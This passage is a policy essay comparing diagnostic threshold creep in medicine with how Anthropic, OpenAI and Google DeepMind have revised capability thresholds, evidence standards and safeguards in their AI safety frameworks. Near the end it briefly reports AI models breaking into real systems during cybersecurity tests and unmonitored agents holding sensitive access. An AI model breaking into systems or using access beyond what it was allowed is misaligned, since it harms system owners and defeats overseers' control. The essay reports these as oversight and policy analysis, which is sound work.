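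People can also lower a threshold out of compassion. A campaign to regard pain as the "fifth vital sign" encouraged doctors to treat any pain score above zero. *Musculoskeletal healthcare* describes the campaign as a possible cause of the US opioid epidemic, but stresses that its supporters wanted to help patients. Drug companies' misleading marketing at the same time made the results much worse.

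New instruments can also lead to more diagnoses. Doctors once diagnosed osteoporosis mainly when a patient had a painful fracture. Once scanners could measure bone density, experts could define the disease by a number and later change that number. More sensitive scans have also led doctors to treat tiny blood clots in the lungs that may be harmless, even though no one lowered a cut-off. Ultrasound had a similar effect on thyroid cancer in South Korea.

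### Missed disease and narrower definitions

Underdiagnosis can also lead to deaths. In their 2014 essay, Moynihan and colleagues acknowledge that underdiagnosis and undertreatment affect a large part of the world's population, and that lower thresholds can improve health. People with very high blood pressure and no symptoms may not learn of it until they have a stroke. A rule that discouraged doctors from measuring blood pressure would prevent some overdiagnosis but leave many of these people untreated.

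But doctors can also help people with untreated disease without lowering a threshold. Sayed and colleagues found that 34.6 million Americans already taking blood-pressure drugs still had readings of at least 130/80. Many of them are at higher risk than the people a wider definition adds, so better care for existing patients could prevent more strokes per person treated. Bandovas and colleagues warn that new patients with mild disease may draw doctors' time and money away from sicker ones.

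Experts have occasionally narrowed the definition of a disease. In 2016, an international group of pathologists removed the word "carcinoma" from the name of a type of thyroid tumour that stays within its capsule and rarely spreads. Patients with this tumour no longer had to be told they had cancer, and doctors had less reason to remove the whole thyroid.

By 2008, the National Osteoporosis Foundation had extended possible treatment to women with a bone-density score below −1.0, but only if they also had more than a 3% chance of a hip fracture within ten years or met other criteria. Welch and colleagues welcomed the use of individual risk but feared that busy doctors would skip the calculation and treat everyone below −1.0. Bandovas and colleagues report that the 2008 guideline increased the prevalence of osteoporosis from 21% to 72%, a figure that InSight+ says applies to elderly women.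 Adding a risk calculation therefore did not stop the definition from expanding, because the foundation set the required risk low enough for most older women to meet it.

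## How capability thresholds have moved in AI safety policies

AI developers rewrite their thresholds much more often than medical committees do. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and three of them changed the threshold for automated AI research. The direction of a change is not always clear, because new wording can cover more models in one respect and fewer in another.

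### Four things that can move

A developer can change four parts of its policy: the written capability threshold, the evidence needed to show that a model has crossed it, the safeguards that follow a positive finding, and the risks the policy covers. Changing the threshold is like moving the blood-pressure cut-off from 140 to 130, while changing the evidence standard is like diagnosing patients after one high reading instead of three.

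These changes can offset each other. For example, a company that raises a threshold but treats every model near it as dangerous may apply safeguards to more models than before. A company can also weaken its policy without moving the threshold, by promising less once a model crosses it.

The table lists the main changes since 2024. Most of the Anthropic entries come from the changelog in Anthropic's current policy, and the Google DeepMind entries come from the announcement by Flynn and colleagues. A dash means the company's announcement or changelog did not link the change to a particular model.

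| Date and policy | Before | After | Models caught | Stated reason | Nearest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024, Anthropic 2.0 | A model that can copy itself and keep running without help needs ASL-3 | The same ability leads only to more tests and preparation | Fewer | The ability, at the level first set, did not call for ASL-3 | – |
| Oct 2024, Anthropic 2.0 | Tests chosen in advance decide | Staff must argue that the model is far enough below the threshold | More | Fixed tests can miss new risks or be too strict | – |
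| Mar 2025, Anthropic 2.1 | One combined AI research threshold | Two levels, each with its own safeguards | Unclear | To clarify which levels need more than ASL-3 | – |
| Mar 2025, Anthropic 2.1 | No threshold for help to state weapons programmes | A threshold for substantial help to moderately resourced ones | More | As above | – |
| Apr 2025, OpenAI 2 | Persuasion is a tracked risk | Persuasion removed | Fewer | It does not fit the definition of severe harm | Recent models rated Medium, two levels below Critical |
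| May 2025, Anthropic 2.2 | ASL-3 security leaves out only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | It leaves out all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state | Same models, weaker security | Few employees could steal a model, and jailbreaks are the likelier danger | Claude Opus 4, released that month |
| Sept 2025, Google DeepMind 3 | No Critical level for manipulation | A Critical level for manipulation | More | To put its research on manipulation into practice | – |
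| Sept 2025, Google DeepMind 3 | Earlier Critical definitions | "Sharpened" definitions | Probably fewer | To reserve the strictest rules for critical threats | – |
| Feb 2026, Anthropic 3.0 | Automates the work of an entry-level researcher | Fits two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Fewer | Part of a general rewrite | Claude Opus 4.6, increasingly hard to clear under the old wording |
| Apr 2026, Anthropic 3.1 | Two years of progress in one | Twice the pace expected without AI's help, or replacement of all research staff | Unclear | Readers had found the wording ambiguous | – |
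| Apr 2026, Google DeepMind 3.1 | Critical levels only | Tracked levels below them | More | To spot less extreme risks sooner | – |
| May 2026, Anthropic 3.3 | Significantly helps make novel weapons | Substitutes for scarce experts | Probably fewer | To follow the threat model better | Claude Mythos 5, later judged to be below the new wording |
| July 2026, Anthropic 3.4 | Twice the pace expected without AI's help | Also twice the fastest past pace | Fewer | AI that only offsets a slowdown should not count | Models of 15 July, which may already have crossed |

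### Anthropic's changes before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in a model's scale. A year later, the company admitted that it could not calculate such a margin with confidence, and version 2.0 replaced it with a general requirement to estimate how further progress would affect the results. Failing the chosen tests had previously been enough to clear a model, but version 2.0 also required staff to make an "affirmative case" explaining why the failure showed that the model was far enough from the threshold.

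Version 2.0 also extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late under the old rule. It argued that the short interval forced teams to hurry and that a longer one would allow better tests. This is sensible, since a rushed test can easily miss a capability. But the company also relaxed a rule after breaking it, as a critic would point out.

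In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to design the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below, and promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The new promise is more flexible, but outsiders get less warning of what the next tests will be.

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, shortly before it first had to meet that standard, with Claude Opus 4. The standard no longer had to protect the model's weights from sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee with wide access, even those not acting for a government. Anthropic reasoned that the feared harm required many people to have an unfiltered model, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely than theft to give them one. The argument is reasonable, although a thief who published the weights would also give everyone an unfiltered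 model. The threshold and the evidence standard stayed the same, so a reader who followed only those would have missed the change.

### Automated AI research

The threshold for AI research has changed more than any other. Under version 2.1, a model reached the lower of two levels if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic would then have to identify the main risks of the model pursuing harmful aims of its own and explain how it had reduced them. A model reached the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

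Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP removed the lower level on 24 February 2026, so staff no longer had to decide whether a model could replace a junior researcher. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had acknowledged that this level was becoming harder to rule out for Claude Opus 4.6. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the one remaining threshold, two years of progress in one, was Anthropic's previous definition of the higher level.

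Anthropic kept part of what the lower level would have required. It had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and version 3.0 introduced regular risk reports on all its public models. But removing the level also removed the policy's early warning. Anthropic acknowledges in the current text that it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with milder safeguards, a description that fits the level it removed.

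In the April version, doubling refers to the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity, because twice the effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, together they give a ninefold improvement. Two normal years give an 81-fold improvement, so a developer that achieves this in one year has doubled its pace. Anthropic also added a second criterion for the threshold, which a model meets if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

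In July, Anthropic narrowed the first route. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI capabilities rose by at most 15 points a year before AI contributed much to research. Progress would now be 8 points a year without AI's help, but is 16 with it. That counts as a doubling under the April wording. The July wording also requires twice the fastest earlier pace, which is 30 points a year, sustained over at least three generations of models. The continuing trend must also seem "likely" to bring even more acceleration, whereas the April wording required only that it "could".

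Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should identify the start of a runaway process, in which AI improves AI ever faster. If AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may continue at a steady pace. This is a good reason if the main danger is speed. It is weaker if the danger is that people lose track of what their AI systems are doing, because that danger depends on how much of the work AI does, and a company could hand most of its research to AI without progressing any faster.

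The models were very close to the threshold by then. Anthropic's August risk report covered its models as of 15 July, a week after the new wording took effect. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of 2 in the public version. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2 but called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR read the private version and calculated that one of its leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that factor would mean a 76-fold improvement in a year instead of 81-fold.

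METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, read the published results and concluded in early November that Anthropic had crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

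Anthropic agreed within days, on different grounds. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which the company determined that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both can be true, because the April wording allows the company to count a doubling it expects but has not yet observed. The threshold now describes the company's overall progress, whereas the level removed in February described what one model could do.

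A decision based on a forecast gives earlier warning than one based on results, but it is harder for outsiders to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Zinner notes that the removed material included forecasts for future models. The filing does not identify the models Anthropic has in mind or give the amount of acceleration it expects from them.

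### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

In March 2025, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covered models that substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. The company rewrote it in February 2026 and again three months later. The February version was broader, covering models that "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19.

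Under the May text, a model must "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic explains that a well-resourced team could use such a model to complete the whole process, from designing and testing the agent to preparing and spreading it. Without the model, the team would need to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

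| Part of the definition | February 2026 | May 2026 | Effect on the number of models caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Helps significantly | Replaces a leading specialist, so that the team can finish the whole process | Fewer |
| Who uses it | For example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts | For example, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes | Unclear |
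| How bad the weapon is | Far worse than COVID-19 | As bad as COVID-19 or worse | More |
| What the model is compared with | Not stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | More, as other models improve |

Suppose a model can greatly improve the design of a virus but can't help much with producing or spreading it. It would probably cross the February threshold if the virus was dangerous enough, but not the May one. A model that guides a team through every step to a weapon about as bad as COVID-19 would cross only the May threshold. Models probably reach the first stage sooner, because helping with one difficult step is easier than replacing an expert throughout. Fewer models therefore probably cross the May threshold, even though it sets a lower level of damage.

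The change also affects what staff have to show in testing. They can show that a model does not substitute for an expert by finding only one essential step where it fails, but to rule out significant help, they have to show that it adds little at any step. A "cannot rule out" standard is therefore easier to meet under the new wording, even though the standard itself has not changed.

The new wording is better in one way. "Significantly" doesn't specify an amount, so Anthropic's testers had to choose a number for it in their trial of Claude Opus 4. Substitution suggests a definite comparison between a team with the model and a similar team with a specialist. A full trial would be expensive and dangerous, but researchers could make the comparison on harmless projects of similar difficulty. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic's thresholds have changed from simple statements to more detailed ones,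 and critics can at least test the details.

Anthropic writes in its changelog that it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the company's report on Claude Opus 4.8 describes the change as a clarification and not a substantive revision. That description is hard to accept, because a clarification settles doubtful cases. This revision changed both the required help and the required damage, so some models that clearly met one definition would fail the other.

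So far, the new wording does not seem to have left any model with weaker protection. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk* reports that Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 to be above the threshold for non-novel weapons and below the one for novel weapons, but applied the safeguards for both. In August, the company still did not say that its models could replace the scarce experts, and it stressed its uncertainty about the risk, according to a news report carried by Webull. Anthropic is therefore applying the safeguards for novel weapons out of its own caution, and under its rules it could remove them without any new evidence about the model.

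### OpenAI's 2023 and 2025 texts

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its framework in December 2023. It tracked four risks: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each risk had four levels, from Low to Critical. OpenAI rated every model before and after adding safeguards, and it could release a model only if the rating after safeguards was Medium or lower.

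The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has only the High and Critical levels, and it rates capability separately from safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two reports for each decision, one on whether the model has crossed a threshold and the other on whether the safeguards are strong enough. This is an improvement because, with a single rating after safeguards, optimism about the filters could hide a dangerous capability.

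Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI also removed persuasion from its safety framework. The company said the framework covers only severe harms of a specific kind, and that persuasion does not fit the criteria. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, rejects this by quoting the old Critical threshold, which described content that could "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief against their own interests. A model with that power could plausibly do severe harm. OpenAI's argument is stronger for the lower levels of persuasion, which it could have dropped while keeping Critical.

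Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later by adding a Critical level for this risk. It covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm. Because the definition requires severe harm, the threshold leaves out ordinary advertising and propaganda but still covers more dangerous attempts to influence people.

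The two OpenAI texts also treat a Critical model differently. The 2023 version required safeguards that reduced the remaining risk to High by the time a model became Critical, even if OpenAI was only developing it. The 2025 version requires a halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The halt does not necessarily make the 2025 version stricter, because a company can specify a safeguard before it works.

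Critics of the 2025 text did not expect this rule to matter soon. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, one critic objected that the High level for cybersecurity depended on "automating" attacks, although models might greatly help human attackers before then. The same critic called the Critical level extremely high. Less than 17 months after publishing the text, OpenAI concluded that a model had reached that level.

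### Astra's path to release

OpenAI kept its cybersecurity threshold the same while it was assessing GPT-6 Astra, but the evidence standard and the safeguards changed over about four weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Decision |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out a Critical level, pauses work that falls short of stricter security, and extends its monitoring of Astra |
| 18 August | It says it will revise the framework, and keeps its largest training run on hold |
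| 28 August | It restarts a large training run |
| 1 September | It concludes that Astra is Critical |
| 3 September | It releases Astra |

The first decision was cautious. OpenAI made it after only a few days of testing and announced it the next day, long before it had the evidence for a firm finding. It compared this response with its response in June 2025, when it began strengthening safeguards because its models were approaching the High level in biology. At that stage, the framework did not require a halt.

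By 18 August, OpenAI had written that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It required its strictest security for any work on Astra or other cyber models, and moved safety research to the secure systems before other projects. Axios reported that most of the document under revision dated from 2023. OpenAI was therefore choosing safeguards for a Critical model while still rewriting the rules that should have specified them.

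The firm finding should have triggered the framework's halt on 1 September, but OpenAI released Astra two days later. The safeguards it had built in August may have met the purpose of the rule, but outsiders cannot tell whether they met the rule itself, because OpenAI has published no Critical standard to compare them with.

As of early December 2026, OpenAI is not known to have published a successor to the framework. Until it does, the next Critical model will also depend on safeguards it chooses just for that model.

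### Tracked Capability Levels and prediabetes

Google DeepMind sharpened its definitions of "Critical" in September 2025 to identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance. In the same update, it extended its safety reviews, which had covered only external releases, to large internal uses of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Flynn and colleagues therefore describe an update that counts fewer situations as critical but applies more scrutiny to some of them.

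Like prediabetes, the Tracked Capability Levels of April 2026 are categories below an existing cut-off, and they bring in more cases without changing the main definition. Both are meant to allow early action, but both risk producing labels, meetings and paperwork that change nothing important.

The comparison is weaker for progression to the next level. More than half of people with prediabetes never develop diabetes, according to the studies described earlier. A released model's capabilities change only as users find better ways to use it. The developer's next model is the one likely to cross the Critical level, and recent progress makes that much more likely than progression from prediabetes to diabetes. A Tracked finding is therefore a fairly good sign that the company should prepare stronger safeguards.

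A Tracked level also covers harm that matters in itself, such as an attack with few victims, whereas doctors care about prediabetes mainly because of what it may lead to. Overdiagnosis is therefore somewhat less of a worry for Tracked levels, since smaller attacks are more common than catastrophes and developers have a better chance of observing them.

A lower category can also make it easier to raise the threshold for the higher one. If the sharper definitions of 2025 excluded some models that would once have been Critical, those models may now count as Tracked, which requires proportionate mitigations but no safety case before release. Google DeepMind named no model whose rating changed, so this is only a possibility. Its own models still seem to fall short of its Critical levels for AI research. FutureSearch reports that the company's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both levels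 as not reached.

gentic.news argues that intermediate levels would help with a bias in the present system. When the evidence is unclear, a company with a single high threshold tends to conclude that its model has not crossed it. With a lower level in place, the same unclear evidence can be enough to justify some action. Google DeepMind has built this into one of its Tracked levels, which a model reaches when staff cannot rule out a loss of human control.

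### Have thresholds risen while evidence standards tightened?

These changes suggest that companies raise or narrow their written thresholds but become more cautious about the evidence. The claim about thresholds is mostly right for those that already existed. Of the seven rewrites of existing capability thresholds in the first table, three clearly cover fewer models, two probably do, and two are unclear.

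Taken together, the policies cover more kinds of danger than in 2023, but several of the older thresholds are harder to reach. Since 2024, Anthropic has added thresholds for AI research, state weapons programmes and sabotage, and Google DeepMind has added manipulation and the Tracked levels. Over the same period, OpenAI dropped persuasion, and Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removal of radiological and nuclear weapons in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which also omitted cyber operations, which Anthropic had previously been actively assessing.

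The second half of the pattern is only partly right, because three decisions were more cautious than waiting for proof. Anthropic applied safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without concluding that it was dangerous, OpenAI restricted Astra on the same basis, and Anthropic based its November 2026 finding on expected progress.

But Anthropic's written standard became less cautious in 2026. Versions 2.0 to 2.2 required staff to show that a model was far enough below each threshold. Since version 3.0, the AI research threshold applies when the company determines that it has been met, so doubt no longer automatically counts as a crossing. In August, Anthropic thought it "plausible" that it had exceeded a factor of 2, so it had not ruled out a doubling. Under the standard it had applied to Opus 4, it would probably have had to act as if it had crossed the threshold.

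Evidence standards have therefore become more cautious mainly in practice rather than in written policy, and mainly for biology and cybersecurity. These practices protect people today, but a company can change them without publishing a new version of its policy.

### Correction or relaxation

Defenders of the changes can point out that companies wrote the first thresholds before anyone had tested models this capable. Some early rules were unworkable, such as the sixfold margin that Anthropic could not measure. Others could discourage honesty. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that a company has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so would trigger very burdensome safeguards or a pause. Companies may report their findings more truthfully if the consequences are manageable.

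The same argument supports the largest change, the removal in version 3.0 of the implied promise to pause if Anthropic could not make a model safe enough. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the promise was never as binding as people thought, because the company had always been able to revise it. The 2023 policy allowed exceptions in an extreme emergency, and the looser 2024 policy allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund first criticised the new version but came to see it more favourably. They concluded that an honest statement of what Anthropic would do was better than a promise it would not keep, and noted that the company had not lowered any existing protection.

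Critics can reply that a company avoids the consequences of breaking a promise by withdrawing it first. Williams and Freund also argue that releasing a model in breach of Anthropic's old policy would have drawn attention from the public and perhaps from regulators. Under the new policy, Anthropic can publicly report that the risk is unacceptably high and release the model anyway. Anthropic has also moved its strongest security standard, meant to stop theft by the best-equipped states, from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry.

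The timing of the changes looks bad, but it can't show whether they were honest corrections or convenient ones. Anthropic removed the junior-researcher level two weeks after admitting that it was getting harder to rule out, and narrowed the replacement a week before the date by which METR thinks Anthropic's models may have crossed it. But people often discover that a definition is flawed only when a real case comes close to it, so both kinds of change would happen at about the same time.

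The direction of the changes is a little more informative. If companies were only correcting mistakes, and thresholds were as likely to be too low as too high, there would be a 1 in 32 chance that after all five changes fewer models would meet the threshold. That figure overstates the evidence, because the changes are not independent and four of the five come from Anthropic. The first thresholds may also have been deliberately cautious, in which case most corrections would raise them. The pattern is still a reason to ask for more evidence than a company's statement that the new wording is clearer.

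Rating the same models under both the old and new wordings would provide some of that evidence. If every model gets the same result, the change was a clarification. If a model meets the old threshold but not the new one, the company would have to explain why that model no longer needs the safeguards. Some of the changes would probably do well in such a test. The April 2026 wording on AI research mostly settled an ambiguity, and the novel-weapons threshold gained a clearer comparison, though it also became harder to reach. Removing the junior-researcher level is the clearest relaxation, because Anthropic left no threshold between ordinary progress and a doubling.

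Even a sincere correction can be threshold creep if the evidence for it is missing. In their changelogs and announcements, the companies cite clarity, practicality and fit with a threat model as reasons for the changes, but they do not estimate how much additional risk a higher threshold would allow or how much benefit it would bring.

Anthropic has paused releases even though it dropped its promise to pause. Version 3.1 of its policy states that the company may pause whenever it sees fit. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Amodei made the announcement in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also proposes principles for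 AI legislation. The pause is stronger than anything the policy then required of Anthropic alone. But no threshold in the policy requires the pause, so none determines when it should end.

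## Who gains when a capability threshold moves

The companies that rewrote these thresholds also had a financial stake in them. In medicine, critics worry that panels with ties to drug companies define diseases too broadly, because every new patient is a possible customer. An AI developer usually has the opposite interest. If it finds that a model is above a threshold, it may have to delay a product or use computing power for monitoring, so a high threshold saves it money.

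A developer also controls more of the process than a medical panel does. It writes the threshold, tests the model, judges the result and pays for the safeguards, whereas a panel sets the cut-off for high blood pressure but other people take the readings and pay for the pills. The developer is more like an airline pilot who takes his own blood pressure and will lose his licence if it is too high.

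The treatment threshold, C ÷ (C + B), gives an idea of how much this could matter. It counts the costs and benefits to society as a whole. A company that considered only its own finances would instead use

c ÷ (c + b),

where c is the part of the cost that the company pays and b is the part of the benefit that it receives. Suppose that B is 99 times C, so society should act above 1%. If the company pays half the cost but would suffer only 1% of the damage from a catastrophe, its own threshold is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.99), or about 34%. A drug company earns money from every patient who takes its drug, healthy or ill, so its financial threshold would be close to zero.

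Real companies are less extreme because their staff also care about the public and their reputations. The calculation shows the direction of the pressure, but not whether the pressure has changed any decision.

### Release dates and competition

Williams and Freund report Anthropic's admission that its old policy discouraged it from declaring a threshold crossed. The admission is good evidence that the incentive existed, but it does not show that the incentive led Anthropic to misjudge a model.

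A positive finding still has consequences under Anthropic's new policy, especially for automated AI research. In the current text, a model that crosses that threshold counts as "highly capable", which can make an outside review compulsory and brings into force two promises about competitors. By narrowing the threshold in July, Anthropic also made these duties harder to trigger. Nothing shows that it wanted to avoid them, and it gave a different reason in its changelog. But it could remove any suspicion by giving outside review a separate trigger that is easier to reach.

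Release dates may affect the quality of the tests more than the final verdict. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* alleges that OpenAI rushed evaluations to avoid delaying a release, but it describes no particular case, so the effect has not been demonstrated. It favors a safety margin so that developers do not have to fit all their testing into the period before a launch.

Companies have also made large sacrifices for safety. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, and Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Both companies had earlier reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, as Cotra notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026).

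The companies slowed this training after their models had broken into real systems, when continuing as usual could also have damaged their reputations. Anthropic reported in a stock-market filing that it had met its AI research threshold, and leaving a risk out of such a filing can lead to lawsuits from investors. These decisions show that companies don't always give in to commercial pressure, but they are weaker evidence of what companies do when nobody is watching closely.

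### When a competitor has a similar model

Competition has had a clearer effect on what companies promise. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic said it would no longer commit on its own to its strongest safeguards. It argued that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic said this had not yet happened, so by its own account it changed its promises because of what competitors might do.

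OpenAI has a narrower rule about marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to existing risk. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to prove that they are stronger.

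The reasoning is partly sound, because B falls if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. But "meaningfully" is vague. Suppose, with invented figures, that a competitor's unprotected model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a pandemic each year, and that OpenAI's model adds 1 in 100,000 with strong safeguards or 5 in 100,000 with weaker ones. Weakening the safeguards raises the total risk by only about 4%, which may not seem meaningful, but it adds $400 million of expected damage a year if a pandemic would do $10 trillion of damage.

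The promise to remain more protective than the other developer sets a low standard. If several companies had the same rule, each could weaken its safeguards until they were only slightly better than those of the least careful company. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could weaken across the industry if companies measure risk relative to their competitors. The critic of OpenAI's framework nevertheless approves of the clause, because it could make OpenAI more willing to admit that its safeguards are inadequate, but does not trust OpenAI to remain more protective than the other developer.

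Competitors' models can also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions, because its Safety Advisory Group considers the existing risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The special conditions for lowering requirements appear only in the marginal-risk clause, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether OpenAI has lowered its standard or applied the existing one.

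Anthropic's appendix on competitors sets out when it will be more cautious.

| Situation | Evidence needed | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and is well ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it keeps its lead |
| Every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, has strong safety measures | Strong evidence that all of them can make such an argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed |
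| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Neither promise to delay in the appendix applies if several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards, which may be the most likely situation. Anthropic also expects it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Any pause would then be voluntary, like the one in November.

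If Anthropic judges that the risk from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because of what competitors are doing, it must use its risk report to compare its models and safeguards with theirs, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Readers can then see the reasoning, but Anthropic still chooses the comparison.

Williams and Freund point out that under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong future safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not keep up. Under the new one, it starts with weaker safeguards and adds more if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Since companies can rarely verify each other's safeguards, Anthropic will probably stay close to the weaker ones much of the time.

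### Who gains from finding danger

A company may also benefit from announcing that its model is dangerous. Customers can infer from a Critical rating in cybersecurity that the model is unusually capable, and limited access can make a product seem more valuable. But there is little evidence that these benefits have influenced a threshold decision. Astra's attacks worked on real software, so a desire for publicity might explain how OpenAI presented the finding but not why the attacks succeeded. That motive would be harder to detect in biology, where the evidence is less direct.

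Some disclosures don't fit the publicity theory because they make the company look careless rather than powerful. For example, one problem Mowshowitz discusses from Anthropic's August Risk Report is an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

Organisations that look for dangerous capabilities could also have a reason to exaggerate them, since they would have less work if everyone thought AI was harmless. But their published results give little evidence that they do. A member of METR's staff helped run the laboratory trial that led several people to lower their estimates of biological risk. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

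Cotra, who works at METR, warns that talk of outside "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An evaluator trying to attract business would be unlikely to say this.

Donors and campaigners could have a less obvious influence by choosing which questions researchers study. If they mainly fund research that looks for dangers, researchers may learn little about how often safeguards obstruct legitimate work. Published data on such obstruction is scarce, which fits this explanation, but developers hold most of the data and have their own reasons not to publish it, so the effect is only a suspicion.

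Large companies might also support regulation because their smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. If compliance cost every company $10 million a year, it would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company with $10 billion in revenue and 10% for one with $100 million. California's law limits this effect because its framework requirement applies to large developers. Anthropic has also recommended sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens.

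*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked AI bill that Anthropic had drafted. Mowshowitz did not consider the bill clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. The draft is evidence that a leading developer tried to shape the rules that govern it, but not that Anthropic wanted to burden its rivals, who would also have benefited from having fewer state laws to follow.

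### How the law changes the incentive

California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues. The fines give companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vaguer. For example, Anthropic broke its old rule on the timing of tests by finishing three days late, which would not have been a violation if the rule had only said "regularly".

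Good evidence can cost more than the fine. The laboratory trial of novices cost almost twice the maximum fine for one violation. A public finding that a company broke its own safety rules might hurt it more than the fine, by damaging its reputation. However, Stelling and colleagues note that what legally counts as a violation is still unclear.

New York's RAISE Act also builds on published frameworks, as Williams and Freund point out. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to give the AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. In principle, this is a better defence against vagueness, because a regulator can object to a weak framework before anyone breaks it. The EU can also impose much larger fines, based on a company's worldwide turnover.

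Nobody has yet shown that these laws made companies' promises vaguer. The twelve policies that Stelling and colleagues scored were already vague before California's law took effect, with a median score of 18%. A company that matched the best of these policies on every criterion would have scored 54%, so more specific promises were possible. Researchers could score the newer versions the same way to see whether they have become more or less specific.

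Companies now separate their legal duties from their voluntary policies, a change that coincided with the laws. Anthropic handles the requirements of SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, partly because the law defines catastrophic risk in its own way. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 has the same purpose, and the company says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Keeping the documents separate could put the most ambitious promises out of regulators' reach, but it could also simply prevent confusion between different definitions.

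The law may also have made it harder for companies to drop a risk. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and made nuclear and radiological weapons a research topic with no threshold, but its legal document covers harmful manipulation and all four kinds of weapon from the 2023 framework. The company has to address these risks, though not necessarily by setting capability thresholds for them.

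### Outside reviewers

Preparing for an outside review has already led one company to find an incident it had missed. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had overlooked, which led it to a fourth incident from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Anthropic might not have looked again if METR had not been expecting the transcripts.

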